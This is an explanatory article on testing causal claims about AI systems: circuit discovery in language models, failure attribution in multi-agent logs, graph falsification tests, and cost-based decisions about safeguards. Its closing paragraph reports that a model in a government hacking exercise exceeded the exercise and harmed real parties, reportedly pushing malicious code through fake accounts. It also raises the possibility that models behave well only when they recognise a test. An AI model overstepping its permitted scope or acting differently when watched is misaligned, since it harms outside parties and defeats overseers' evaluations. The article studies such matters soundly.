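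If Mahale's circuits were interchangeable, the disagreement would matter much less. Mahale replies that interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts, and that these do not. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, which is almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each was right. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

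This reply is weaker than it looks for the smallest and largest circuits. The smallest, a third of the total, were right only about 51% of the time, so they had hardly captured a mechanism they could share. The largest were right about 95% of the time, so a kappa near zero means only that their few errors fell on different prompts. But neither explanation works for the sizes in between, where kappa stayed below 0.05.

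Differences in method may explain some of the conflict. Mahale used edge attribution patching and related methods, while Makou and colleagues relied mainly on ACDC. On the copying task in the larger models, one of those related methods recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. Some of the disagreement in Mahale's study may therefore come from poor circuits. Nobody has repeated that study with ACDC.

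### Removing the unstable connections

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) offers a partial remedy that works with any discovery algorithm. The method deletes each example in the dataset with a fixed probability p, uses the remaining examples to search for a circuit, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the final circuit only if more than a share τ of the searches would include it. If neither inclusion nor exclusion is that consistent, the method abstains and leaves the component out.

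They prove, with 99.9% confidence, that these decisions would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples, where

r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p

rounded down. With their usual settings for images, τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to a single example. Stronger guarantees require deleting more. The largest they report covers 59 changes, for which each search can use only about 1% of the examples.

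The circuits also became smaller without losing accuracy. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit had 58% fewer connections than the ordinary one. In an image model's circuit for digital watches, the method mostly dropped neurons that responded to hands, wrists and other things that often appear near a watch.

The guarantee covers changes to the dataset but not to the analyst's other choices. In Mahale's study, the sampled prompts had the least influence of the seven choices on the final statement, so certification would have left most of that disagreement in place. An analyst can also certify a wrong circuit if the method makes the same mistake nearly every time.

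### How interpretability teams rate their tools

Anthropic's interpretability team has full access to its own models and built the attribution graphs that revealed Claude's planned rhymes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how a network works, which proved difficult, and now prioritizes safety work that can produce results within 18 months. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on this, but the team does not consider such tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

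Lindsey also explains that the team can't go back to relying on what models write, because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Their written reasoning may therefore reveal less about what caused an action, so a safety team may have to use internal evidence even where it is imperfect.

### Tracing failures through agent logs

People usually analyze logs from deployed agents to find which step caused a failure. Wang's AgentTrace links each action to the same agent's next action, to the receipt of any message it sends, and to any action that uses its data. It then works backward from the error to collect every earlier step that could have led to it, and ranks these candidates by features such as their position in the run.

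AgentTrace put the true cause first in 94.9% of 550 failures, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4 reading the log. But Wang generated all of these failures artificially, gave each a single cause, and placed 60% of the causes at the second or third step. A version of AgentTrace that ranked candidates by position alone was right 87.3% of the time. Wang may be right that early planning mistakes also do the most harm in real systems, but a method tuned to this pattern will probably do worse on systems that fail in other ways.

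Ma and colleagues use statistical tests as well as the order of events. To find the responsible agent, they combine a graph of the data flow with an estimate of how much each agent matters to the team, and simulate whether the task would have succeeded if that agent had worked normally. To find the decisive step, they describe each step by features such as its complexity and timing, and test which steps remain related when they hold fixed a numerical summary of the task and settings. They then rank the steps by their estimated effect on the failure.

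They tested this on Who&When, a public set of 184 failures in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Some failures come from automatically generated teams and have 5 to 10 steps, while the rest come from a hand-built system and have up to 130. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system |
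|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 54.3 | 12.5 | 55.2 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 35.2 | 25.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| Ma and colleagues | 48.5 | 36.2 | 56.8 | 18.2 |

The causal method was the best at finding the step, but it still picked the wrong one in almost two-thirds of the short runs and more than four-fifths of the long ones. It was no better overall at finding the agent than GPT-4o was when asked to read the log. Ma and colleagues also reserved only a tenth of the data for testing, about 18 failures, so one more correct answer would raise the overall accuracy by more than five percentage points.

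Their repair experiment is more encouraging. They took 50 failed runs, had GPT-4o correct the step that their method identified as the cause of the failure, and ran the task again from there. This succeeded in 37.8% of cases, compared with 18.3% after a random change. A comparison with repairs based on GPT-4o's own diagnosis would have shown more clearly what the causal analysis added.

Later methods have improved on these results. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) reports the best accuracy at finding the step at fault on both parts of Who&When, but for every method it tested, finding the step remained markedly harder than finding the agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that the agent is easier to find because a method can name the right agent while blaming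 the wrong step by that agent.

Part of the difficulty is that the people who wrote the reference answers for Who&When had to judge afterwards which mistake was decisive. According to *ReCast* (2026), the makers of a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoided this by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the case only if the run then failed. This gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause, though *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these cases have more than one acceptable answer.

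### A busy server

When Ma and colleagues stopped holding a summary of the recorded conditions fixed, their method's accuracy at finding the step fell from 36.2% to 22.3%, below that of GPT-4o reading one step at a time. But an analyst can only hold fixed what the log contains, and an invented example shows what happens when the log leaves out a common cause.

A research agent and a fact-checking agent use the same search server. Neither receives anything from the other, so the designers' graph has no arrow between them. The server is overloaded in 20% of runs, but the log doesn't record this. Each agent's search times out half the time when the server is overloaded and 5% of the time when it isn't, independently of the other agent. The log will then show:

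P(research times out) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14

P(both time out) = 0.2 × 0.5² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.052

P(checking times out | research did) = 0.052 / 0.14 = 0.37

P(checking times out | research did not) = (0.14 − 0.052) / 0.86 = 0.10

The fact-checker is more than three times as likely to time out if the research agent has timed out than if it hasn't. In a log of 290 runs, the same number as in the calculator study, the expected correlation between their timeouts is 0.27. Unrelated variables would produce a correlation that strong less than once in 100,000 attempts, so a discovery algorithm will connect the two agents. Because the research agent always goes first, an algorithm that uses the order of events will draw the arrow from the research agent to the fact-checker.

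An engineer who believed this arrow might give the research agent a stored copy of its search results, so that it never times out. The graph predicts that the fact-checker's timeouts will drop from 14% of runs to 10%. But they will stay at 14%, because the server will be as busy as before.

If the team had recorded the load, the connection would have disappeared. An imperfect record is less useful, as the last row of the table shows. That row includes only the runs that pass a health check, which is assumed to detect 80% of overloads and never raise a false alarm.

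| Runs included | Fact-checker times out if research did | Fact-checker times out if research did not |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 10% |
| Overloaded server | 50% | 50% |
| Normal server | 5% | 5% |
| Passed the health check | 20% | 6% |

The remaining overloads are enough to keep the two agents related.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) tests a suspected step by running it again several times and measuring how much the outcomes change. Its validation so far used artificial failures with known causes. In the server example, the engineers would also have to rerun the original step without changing it. Otherwise, if the server had recovered before the replay, both agents would succeed and the research agent would seem to have caused the original failure.

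### Claims that have held up

Some claims learned from AI systems have been much more stable than others. Claims about what a log directly records, such as which agent called a tool or received a message, are as reliable as the logging. The arrows that AgentTrace draws from messages and data are equally reliable if one reads them only as possible routes of influence.

Inside neural networks, the connections that a search finds under many conditions also tend to reappear when researchers repeat the search. Makou and colleagues ran each search three times with new data. Of the connections that appeared for every group of words, 57% to 82% turned up in all three runs, compared with 1% to 2% of those specific to one group. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most groups were sufficient to recover at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Researchers can therefore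 repeat a search and keep only the connections that appear in most runs.

The shared part included nearly all of a copying mechanism that researchers had described in other models. In it, some attention heads record which word came before each word, and others use that record to find where the current sequence appeared earlier and copy what followed it. Makou and colleagues also cite Tigges and others, who followed two circuits through training and across model sizes and found that the algorithm stayed the same while the components carrying it out changed. Claims about the steps of a computation therefore seem more stable than claims about where it happens, the kind that did badly in Mahale's study. But the evidence comes from simple, well-studied tasks, and the XOR networks show that even the steps can be ambiguous.

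Different research groups have also found similar effects from large, simple interventions. For example, two of the rhyming studies changed the rhyme by altering the activation at the last word of the first line.

A circuit is less reliable when it omits a connection than when it includes one, because a search for the smallest circuit will usually discard one of two redundant routes. A designer who expects a connection that the circuit lacks may well be right.

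## Telling a wrong belief from a wrong discovery

Experts and discovery algorithms are both wrong too often for a team to always side with one of them. The team can instead run falsification tests on both the experts' graph and the algorithm's graph. These tests can reject a proposed causal graph but can't prove it. They mostly use existing logs, so they take less work than interventions, and their results can replace some of the guesswork in judging how far the belief and the discovery method are each at fault.

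### Comparing a graph with shuffled versions of itself

Under the causal Markov condition, every graph implies a list of independences. Take the chain

vague instruction → narrow query → empty result → escalation

This implies three independences. The result is independent of the instruction among runs with the same query, and escalation is independent of the instruction and of the query among runs with the same result. An analyst can test all three against the log and count how many fail.

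It is hard to know how many failed independence tests should count against a graph, because the tests raise false alarms at a rate that depends on the data and tends to rise as the analyst holds more variables fixed. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) simulated data from known graphs and found that as many as 20% of a true graph's independences could appear to fail, even after standard corrections for running many tests. A team that insisted on no failures would reject almost every correct graph with more than a few variables.

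Eulig and colleagues therefore compare the graph with copies of itself in which they have shuffled the variables' names. A shuffled copy has the same shape, so it implies the same number of independences and holds the same numbers of variables fixed, but the independences concern different variables. If V(G) is the number of independences implied by graph G that the data violate, the test computes

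p = P(V(shuffled G) ≤ V(G))

The p-value is the share of shuffled copies of the graph that fit the data at least as well as the original. If it is 0.05 or less, the graph fits the data significantly better than random.

Some graphs are too small for this test. Four names can be assigned to the chain above in 24 ways, and two of these, the original and its exact reverse, imply the same independences. Even if the chain fits the data perfectly, p will be 2/24, or 0.083, so it cannot pass at the 5% level. Eulig and colleagues check for this first by computing the share of shuffled copies that are equivalent to the original. With five variables in the chain, the share falls to 2/120, or 0.017, and the test becomes usable.

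They call a graph "falsified" if it could have passed but did not beat chance. That is a strong word, because a true graph can fail when there is too little data, as some ten-variable graphs did in their simulations with only ten observations. A hidden common cause can also make a graph fail even though every arrow in it is right.

### Cloud services and proteins

Eulig and colleagues tried the test on six days of monitoring data from a pet adoption application on Amazon's cloud. The application consists of small programs, called services, that call one another. A service has to wait for an answer from any service it calls, so a slow service slows its callers. Engineers can therefore get a causal graph of delays by reversing the arrows in the graph of calls. The causal graph had 39 services and 40 arrows, and the data had 432 observations, each an average over 20 minutes.

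The data violated 22% of the independences that this graph implied, although tests at the 5% level should reject only about 5% if the graph were correct. But fewer than one in 200 shuffled copies of the graph fit the data as well. A team that looked only at the violation rate might have discarded the graph without learning this. The result is encouraging for designers of multi-agent systems, who can often read a similar graph from their code.

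Experts who know much of the true graph can still fail to beat random copies. Eulig and colleagues also simulated experts who knew all the arrows among 80% of the variables and guessed the rest. On all three real datasets in the study, these experts' graphs were on average not significantly better than random.

One of the three was the protein-signaling dataset, where the graph that biologists accept passed with a p of 0.031. Eulig and colleagues then used three discovery algorithms to learn graphs from half of the observations and tested those graphs on the other half, repeating this 50 times. The graphs from LiNGAM were significantly better than random, but those from NOTEARS and CAM were not. A biologist who disagreed with the NOTEARS graphs would have had good reason not to defer to them.

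Passing the test is weaker evidence for a discovered graph than for the designers' graph. An algorithm such as PC chooses its arrows to match the independences in the data, so its graph will match many of them. Only independences that the algorithm didn't use, and that don't follow from the ones it did use, are evidence for the graph. Eulig and colleagues chose three algorithms that don't rely solely on independence tests, but still advise caution.

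### Testing a graph with a single incident

*Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, July 2026) presents tests of the stricter hypothesis that the graph is true. One anomalous event can be enough to reject it.

When one part of a system breaks, the other parts usually go on working by their normal rules, though with abnormal inputs. If the graph is right, then every variable other than the root cause should have a fairly ordinary value given its direct causes. The simplest of the tests works like this:

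1. Use ordinary runs to learn how each variable depends on its direct causes in the graph.
2. For each variable in the incident, estimate the probability of a value at least as extreme as the observed one, given the values of its direct causes. The variable's score is the negative natural logarithm of this probability.
3. Leave out the root cause and add up the other scores. Call the number of scores L and their sum S.
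4. Compute the p-value:

p = e^(−S) · (1 + S + S²/2! + … + S^(L−1)/(L−1)!)

If the graph is true, the scores are independent and follow a standard exponential distribution, which is where the formula comes from.

In an invented case, a research agent searches the web and writes a report, which a second agent then checks. According to the designers' graph, search time affects how long the research agent runs, which affects the length of the report, which affects how long the check takes. One morning an engineer misconfigures the search server and searches become very slow. Search time is therefore the root cause, and the other three variables score as follows:

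| Variable | Direct cause in the designers' graph | Chance of a value this extreme | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report length | Research agent's running time | 67% | 0.4 |
| Research agent's running time | Search time | 33% | 1.1 |
| Fact-checker's running time | Report length | 0.15% | 6.5 |

The sum is 8.0, so

p = e^(−8) · (1 + 8 + 32) = 0.014

and the designers' graph fails at the 5% level. The scores also suggest where to look. The fact-checker took far longer than the length of the report can explain, perhaps because it uses the same search server, in which case the graph lacks an arrow from search time to the fact-checker's running time.

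Orchard and colleagues also give a version that uses only the highest score. Here its p-value is 1 − (1 − e^(−6.5))³, or 0.0045. It is better at catching a single serious error, while the sum is better when many arrows are somewhat wrong. A team should choose between them before it sees the scores, because picking the smaller p-value afterwards would produce too many false alarms.

If the team doesn't know the root cause but is sure there was only one, it can leave out each variable in turn and use the largest p-value. If search time itself scored 9, the largest p-value would still be 0.014, and the graph would still fail. If search time scored only 4, leaving out the fact-checker would give a p-value of 0.088, and the graph would pass because the trouble might have started in the fact-checker.

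In a thousand ordinary runs, one or two fact-checks will score 6.5 or more by chance. If the team tests the graph on a run it picked because the fact-check was strangely slow, it may well reject a correct graph. The team should instead use incidents it learned about in another way, such as through a server alert or a faulty update.

The test can only find errors in parts of the graph that the fault affected. It works best when an affected variable has no causes in the graph, or only unaffected ones, or when an arrow points backwards. It usually misses an unnecessary arrow, since adding an irrelevant cause hardly changes the prediction.

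### Disagreement as evidence

A difference between the designers' graph and one learned from the data is, alone, very weak evidence against the designers. Orchard and colleagues tried a simpler test, which learns a graph from the data with a discovery algorithm called GRaSP and rejects the proposed graph if the two are not equivalent. On simulated systems of 20 variables with 1,000 observations each, the test rejected almost every graph, including the true ones. It did the same on measurements from the Causal Chambers, laboratory devices whose causal structure is known.

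### Better than chance but not true

Orchard and colleagues also tested a reversed call graph. Their data came from *The PetShop Dataset* (2023), which records the response times of a pet adoption site in normal operation and after deliberately introduced faults. According to *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions* (2025), the dataset has 68 faults, each with one known root cause. Orchard and colleagues used 18 of them, under three levels of traffic.

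The permutation test found the call graph better than random at every level of traffic. The outlier tests rejected the same graph more often than their false alarm rate would explain, and in heavy traffic they rejected it for almost every event. These results are compatible because the tests start from opposite assumptions:

| | Permutation test | Outlier test |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption it tries to reject | The graph is no better than random | The graph is true |
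| Meaning of a small p-value | Good news for the graph | Bad news for the graph |
| Data needed | Ordinary observations | Ordinary observations and at least one incident |

A graph with 36 correct arrows out of 40 will easily beat its shuffled copies, but it can still be wrong about how a particular fault spreads.

The rejection isn't conclusive, because it comes from a simplified version of the outlier test. This version avoids estimating how each variable depends on its causes. Instead, it compares how unusual each variable is with how unusual its causes are, because weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. Its guarantee requires that no two variables are linked by more than one path, whichever way the arrows point. The graph that Eulig and colleagues tested breaks this condition, since it has 39 variables and more than the 38 arrows that would be possible without a second path. The PetShop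 graph may well break it too. The full version of the test doesn't need this condition, and it rejected the PetShop graph even more often. However, it also rejected the known graph of the Causal Chambers slightly too often, and Orchard and colleagues suspect estimation errors were the reason.

Most plausibly, the call graph is largely right but incomplete. Heavy traffic can slow many services at once, and a call graph has no variable for traffic. This would explain why the rejections were concentrated there, although Orchard and colleagues did not test the explanation.

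The outlier test is also better suited to discovered graphs. When Orchard and colleagues applied it to graphs that LiNGAM had learned from simulated data, it rejected graphs with more errors more often. The permutation test accepted most of the graphs, probably because LiNGAM had fitted them to the same data that the test used. The outlier test used an incident that was not in that data.

### Resampling the data

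Analysts can resample the data behind a causal graph, just as researchers did with circuits. *An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques* (Banerjee, Andrews and Kummerfeld, 2025) tested this on simulated datasets with known graphs. It drew 100 new samples from each dataset, ran a causal search on every sample, and used the share of searches that connected two variables as the probability that a connection exists. These probabilities were reasonably accurate, and keeping only connections found in at least half of the searches helped to exclude false ones. The probabilities apply only to whether two variables are connected, not to the direction of the arrow between them.

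The usual way of resampling, the bootstrap, draws runs with replacement, so a sample of 290 from a log of 290 contains many duplicates and carries only about as much information as 145 independent runs. If the algorithm treats all 290 as independent, it will overestimate the strength of the evidence and draw too many lines. Banerjee and colleagues got good results in many situations by correcting the sample size, or by drawing 90% of the observations without replacement and penalizing extra lines more heavily, but no method was best in every situation.

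Resampling should also keep related observations together. *CoLaDAG* (2026), a study of gut bacteria in mice, resampled both single measurements and whole mice, and its baseline algorithms' arrows looked less stable with whole mice. Of the 284 arrows its own method found in the full data, only 60 appeared in at least 60% of the searches when it resampled whole mice. For AI agents, this means resampling whole runs instead of individual tool calls, because the calls within a run influence each other.

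Stable results can still be wrong. *Sample Dependence-Aware Blind Source Separation for Linear Causal Discovery* (2026) compared several methods on brain scans. For one pair of brain networks, one method inferred that the first influenced the second in 79% of resamples, while another inferred the opposite in 86%. A team that ran only one of these methods would have seen a stable result and no sign of a problem.

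### Checking the algorithm against its own tests

PC runs many independence tests, and its final graph sometimes contradicts their results. *How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) defines a coherency score, the share of the algorithm's own test results that agree with the graph it returns. The score requires no new tests or knowledge of the true graph. If the algorithm's assumptions hold and every test is right, the score is 1.

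The score is most useful when the analyst computes it on larger and larger parts of the data. It will climb towards 1 if the only problem is a small sample, but level off below 1 if an assumption is false in a way that the tests can detect. Faltenbacher and colleagues found this plateau in simulations with hidden common causes, but they warn that slow improvement can be hard to tell from a plateau.

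Comparing two algorithms can narrow down the cause. Suppose four agents sit in a ring, and each pair of neighbors shares a different unrecorded server. Even with perfect tests, PC's graph would score 15/16, because no graph of direct effects among the four agents matches all the results. FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, would score 1. A team that saw this difference would have reason to look for something missing from the log.

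A perfect score doesn't guarantee a correct graph. Suppose a vague instruction makes the query slightly narrower, and a narrow query slightly lowers the number of results, with each effect about a fifth of a standard deviation. The correlation between instruction and results is then only about 0.04, and a standard test on 290 runs will miss it about nine times in ten. PC will conclude that the two are independent and draw

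instruction → query ← results

This agrees with every test that PC ran, so the score is 1, but the second arrow is backwards. The designers know that the query comes first, so they would be right to object.

### Leaving variables out

The same mistake shows up if the analyst changes the set of variables. Replace the instruction with server outages, which are independent of the query and also reduce the number of results. PC will now correctly draw

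query → results ← outage

The two graphs point the arrow between query and results in opposite directions, so the analyst can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the true graph.

Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Compatibility*, developed this into a general check. They run an algorithm on all the variables and then on several subsets, and look for contradictions between the resulting graphs. Some differences are legitimate. If the true graph is A → B → C and the analyst leaves out B, the algorithm should draw A → C. If the analyst leaves out a common cause, its effects should remain related. They therefore first work out what the full graph implies for each subset, and count only the differences that this doesn't explain.

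Resampling might not find such contradictions. If two effects cancel exactly, the misleading independence is in every sample, however large. Changing the variables can expose it because doing so changes what the algorithm infers from that independence.

On 100 simulated datasets, graphs with more contradictions tended to contain more errors, with a correlation of 0.52 after allowing for how dense the true graphs were. When Faller and colleagues used the number of contradictions to choose between two settings of an algorithm, they got the better graph 68% of the time and the worse one 28% of the time. On the protein data, two of the four results they examined had medium to bad scores, and the results with good scores were the closest to the accepted graph.

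The check applies to the algorithm's performance on a dataset, not to any one graph. An algorithm can return the true graph for the full set of variables and still contradict itself when run on a subset. Faller and colleagues argue that one shouldn't trust such an algorithm, because it was right by luck. An algorithm that connects every pair of variables and marks each pair as possibly sharing a hidden common cause will never contradict itself, so it passes the check even though its output is useless.

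Another response is to use an algorithm that leaves doubtful arrows undecided. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) shows how cancelling effects can create a false connection as well as hide a true one. Suppose risky tasks trigger a safeguard, and both the risk and the safeguard affect the numbers of errors and complaints. If the safeguard exactly offsets the risk, PC will find risk unrelated to errors and to complaints, and will remove the lines connecting risk to each. As with the false constraint on task difficulty, PC then never runs the test that holds risk fixed, so it keeps a false line between errors and complaints.

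Their algorithm chooses which variables to hold fixed from a wider neighborhood, so it does run the test. If different tests imply different directions, it marks the arrows as ambiguous. With the ambiguous arrows resolved in the most favorable way, the expected share of false discoveries is at most

(Δ + 1) · α + q

where Δ is the largest number of direct connections that any variable has, α is the significance level, and q is the chance that a preliminary step misses a relevant connection. With Δ = 4 and α and q both at 0.01, the limit is 6%. The guarantee assumes linear effects, normally distributed noise and no hidden common causes, which rules out many agent logs.

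### Different cases

Sometimes the expert's belief and the causal model both pass the tests because each is right about part of the system. For instance, a language model may handle different prompts in different ways, and the belief and the causal model may be based on different prompts.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first showed how circuit discovery can hide this. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct addition problems and puzzles about which object is in which box. They scored the circuits for faithfulness, where 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the model's behavior. The circuit found with the addition problems scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on the box puzzles, and the circuit found with the box puzzles scored only 0.12 on addition. The model therefore seems to use different mechanisms for the two tasks.

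They then mixed the two sets of prompts equally and searched again. The new circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as high as the separate circuits. Of its connections, 28% were in both earlier circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit, and 2% in neither. An analyst who saw only the high scores might have wrongly concluded that the two tasks shared one mechanism.

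The same can happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tried it on related variants, in up to three models. This gave 136 pairs:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Each circuit works on the other variant | 43 |
| Only one of the two circuits works on the other variant | 86 |
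| Neither circuit works on the other variant | 7 |

In one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. If two teams each studied a different one of these kinds of question, both could report a well-tested circuit and appear to contradict each other.

The seven pairs in the last row are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. When transfer works in only one direction, one circuit may contain the other plus extra parts. The search could also explain part of the failure, since Makou and colleagues found that a search may pick one of several interchangeable routes. But the test here was whether a circuit works on the other prompts, not whether it has the same connections, so the failures are harder to dismiss as harmless differences between equivalent circuits.

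Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery as a remedy. They record how much each connection matters for each prompt, group prompts with similar patterns, and then search for a circuit within each group. When they mixed different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. For the seven pairs of variants in which neither variant's circuit worked on the other, the method largely put the two variants into different groups. In four of these pairs, the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones, so Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses.

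A team can do the same with agent logs if it divides the runs by something known before they start, such as task type or model version. It shouldn't divide them by outcome, because of Berkson's paradox.

### Different variables

The two sides may also be using variables that are too coarse. In an invented log, server load causes timeouts, and permission errors cause escalations to a human, but the team records timeouts and permission errors together as "tool errors". Since load affects tool errors and tool errors lead to escalations, the designers draw

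load → tool errors → escalations

This implies that load and escalations are related, and the data show that they aren't. PC finds that each is related to tool errors but not to the other, so it draws

load → tool errors ← escalations

This graph fits the data, but the designers know from the code that escalations come after errors. Each side can refute the other's graph, and both are wrong. If the team records the two kinds of error separately, it finds that load causes timeouts and permission errors cause escalations, which resolves the disagreement.

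*Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) shows how to check whether merging variables has done this kind of damage. A merger is valid if the merged variables have the same independences as the groups of original variables they replace. The analyst can repeat the algorithm's tests on the original variables and compare the results, without learning a full graph of them. This is more reliable than comparing two learned graphs, because one early mistake in learning a graph can cause others.

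### From symptom to next check

Teams will often see several symptoms at once, and they can combine the checks. Each row of the table gives the most likely explanation, but others are possible.

| Symptom | Likely culprit | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The two graphs differ only in arrows that passive data can't orient | Neither side | Use the known order of events, or intervene |
| The designers' graph is no better than its shuffled copies | The designers' beliefs, or a hidden common cause that affects many variables | See whether the violated independences involve the same few variables |
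| The designers' graph beats its shuffled copies but fails on an incident | A few missing or reversed arrows | Examine the variable with the highest score and look for a missing cause |
| The disputed connection appears in fewer than half of the resamples | Too little data | Collect more runs, and resample whole runs |
| The coherency score keeps rising as data are added | Too little data | Collect more runs before changing either graph |
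| The coherency score levels off below 1 | A false assumption of the algorithm | Run FCI, and record suspected common causes |
| Two algorithms give stable but opposite arrows | A false assumption of at least one algorithm | Check each algorithm's assumptions about noise and linearity, or intervene |
| An arrow reverses when the analyst changes the set of variables | A weak or cancelled effect, or a hidden common cause | Repeat the tests behind that arrow with more data and other variables held fixed |
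| Each graph fits some runs or prompts but not others | Neither side, because the system works in more than one way | Group the cases by something known beforehand and search within each group |
| Each side can refute the other's graph | Variables that are too coarse | Split the variable at the center of the dispute and search again |
| Both graphs pass every check | Unknown | Intervene on the disputed arrow |

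## What a safety team should do before the conflict is resolved

Falsification tests and interventions take time, and the system usually keeps running while the team does them. A safety team therefore has to decide what to do about a disputed arrow before it knows whether the arrow is real. That decision depends on how bad each mistake would be as well as on who is probably right.

### A safeguard against an unlikely arrow

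The designers of the invented agent say that a user's stated job title has no direct effect on whether the agent agrees to a request, but a discovery algorithm drew an arrow from job title to agreement. Under the Bayesian calculation for the weaker discovery method, the arrow has a 0.25 chance of being real. If it is real, people can get things they shouldn't by claiming to be doctors or administrators, and the company will lose 20 (in tens of thousands of dollars, say). A filter that deletes job titles before the agent reads a request would cost 1 and prevent the whole loss.

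Without the filter, the expected loss is 0.25 × 20 = 5. With it, the company pays 1 whether or not the arrow is real. The team should therefore install the filter even though the designers are probably right. In general, a safeguard that costs C and fully averts a loss L is worth having if the probability p that the discovery is right satisfies

p > C / L

which here means p > 0.05.

The 0.25 depended on a number the team had made up, and other values of that number gave results from 0.19 to 0.53. All of these justify the filter. The designers' opinion before the discovery also justifies it, since they were 90% sure, which left a 0.10 chance of being wrong. If they had considered how much harm a mistake could do, they could have justified the filter without any causal discovery.

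The team could also test the arrow by changing the job titles in saved requests and rerunning the agent. If the test is decisive and the team runs it before buying the filter, the team will buy the filter only if the arrow is real, at an expected cost of 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. Buying it regardless costs 1, so the test is worth up to 0.75.

A less reliable test may be worth nothing. Suppose it detects a real arrow 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If it finds nothing, the chance that the arrow is real falls to

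0.25 × 0.2 / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.95) = 0.066

This is still above 0.05, so the team would want the filter regardless of the test result. With the same false alarm rate, the test must detect more than 85% of real arrows to be able to change the decision. If it detects 95%, the test is worth 0.475.

### When waiting is right

Other figures lead to other decisions:

| Cost of the safeguard | Loss it averts | Chance the arrow is real | Threshold | Better choice without a test | Most a decisive test is worth |
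|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | Install | 0.75 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.05 | Wait | 0.38 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | Wait | 0.50 |
| 8 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.40 | Wait | 3.00 |

The last row might describe withdrawing the agent from use. The team shouldn't do that on a 0.25 chance, but it should be willing to spend four times as much on a test as in the first row, because both possible mistakes would now cause large losses. A safeguard that works only partly also has a higher threshold. If the filter averted a tenth of the loss, it would be worth using only if the chance were above 0.5.

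Timing can matter more than any of these figures. Suppose the loss of 20 would build up evenly over a year and the test takes a week. Waiting for the result adds an expected loss of 0.25 × 20 / 52, or about 0.10. If the team must pay for the whole filter upfront, testing first costs about 0.35 on average (0.10 for the week and 0.25 for the filter), plus the cost of the test. Installing the filter immediately costs 1, so the team should wait for the result.

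But if the filter's harm also builds up evenly, for instance because it annoys users a little every day, a week of filtering does only 0.02 of harm. The team should then switch it on while the test runs. The best first response is often a restriction that does little harm over a short time and is easy to lift, even if it would do too much harm to keep. If the whole loss could occur on the first day, waiting a week does not reduce it.

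### Alarming and reassuring discoveries

Suppose the filter is already running, and a new search finds no arrow from job title to agreement. The threshold for removing the filter is still 0.05, but the search may not be accurate enough to bring the probability that the arrow exists below it. The next table uses the same detection rate of 80% and false alarm rate of 5%, and applies only if the discovery method's assumptions hold.

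| Chance the arrow is real beforehand | After a search that finds it | After a search that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.17 |

One alarming result is enough to justify a filter even if the team had given the arrow only a 1% chance of existing, but a team that started above 20% should keep its filter after one reassuring result. This follows from a loss 20 times the cost of the safeguard, without any special rule in favor of caution. A second clean search would lower the probability from 0.50 to 0.04 if its errors were independent of the first one's, but a search of the same log will tend to miss the same things.

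Another reason to demand more evidence before removing a safeguard is that the log was recorded with the safeguard on. While the filter runs, the agent never sees a job title, so the log will show no effect of job titles, even if they would have a strong effect without the filter. The team can learn what removing the filter would do only by switching it off, preferably in a copy of the system that can't affect real users.

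Even then, the copy may not behave like the original. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. Newer models did better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The models may have had better training, in which case a developer could reasonably relax some restrictions. But they may instead have recognized that they were being tested, and then the good behavior might vanish in real use.

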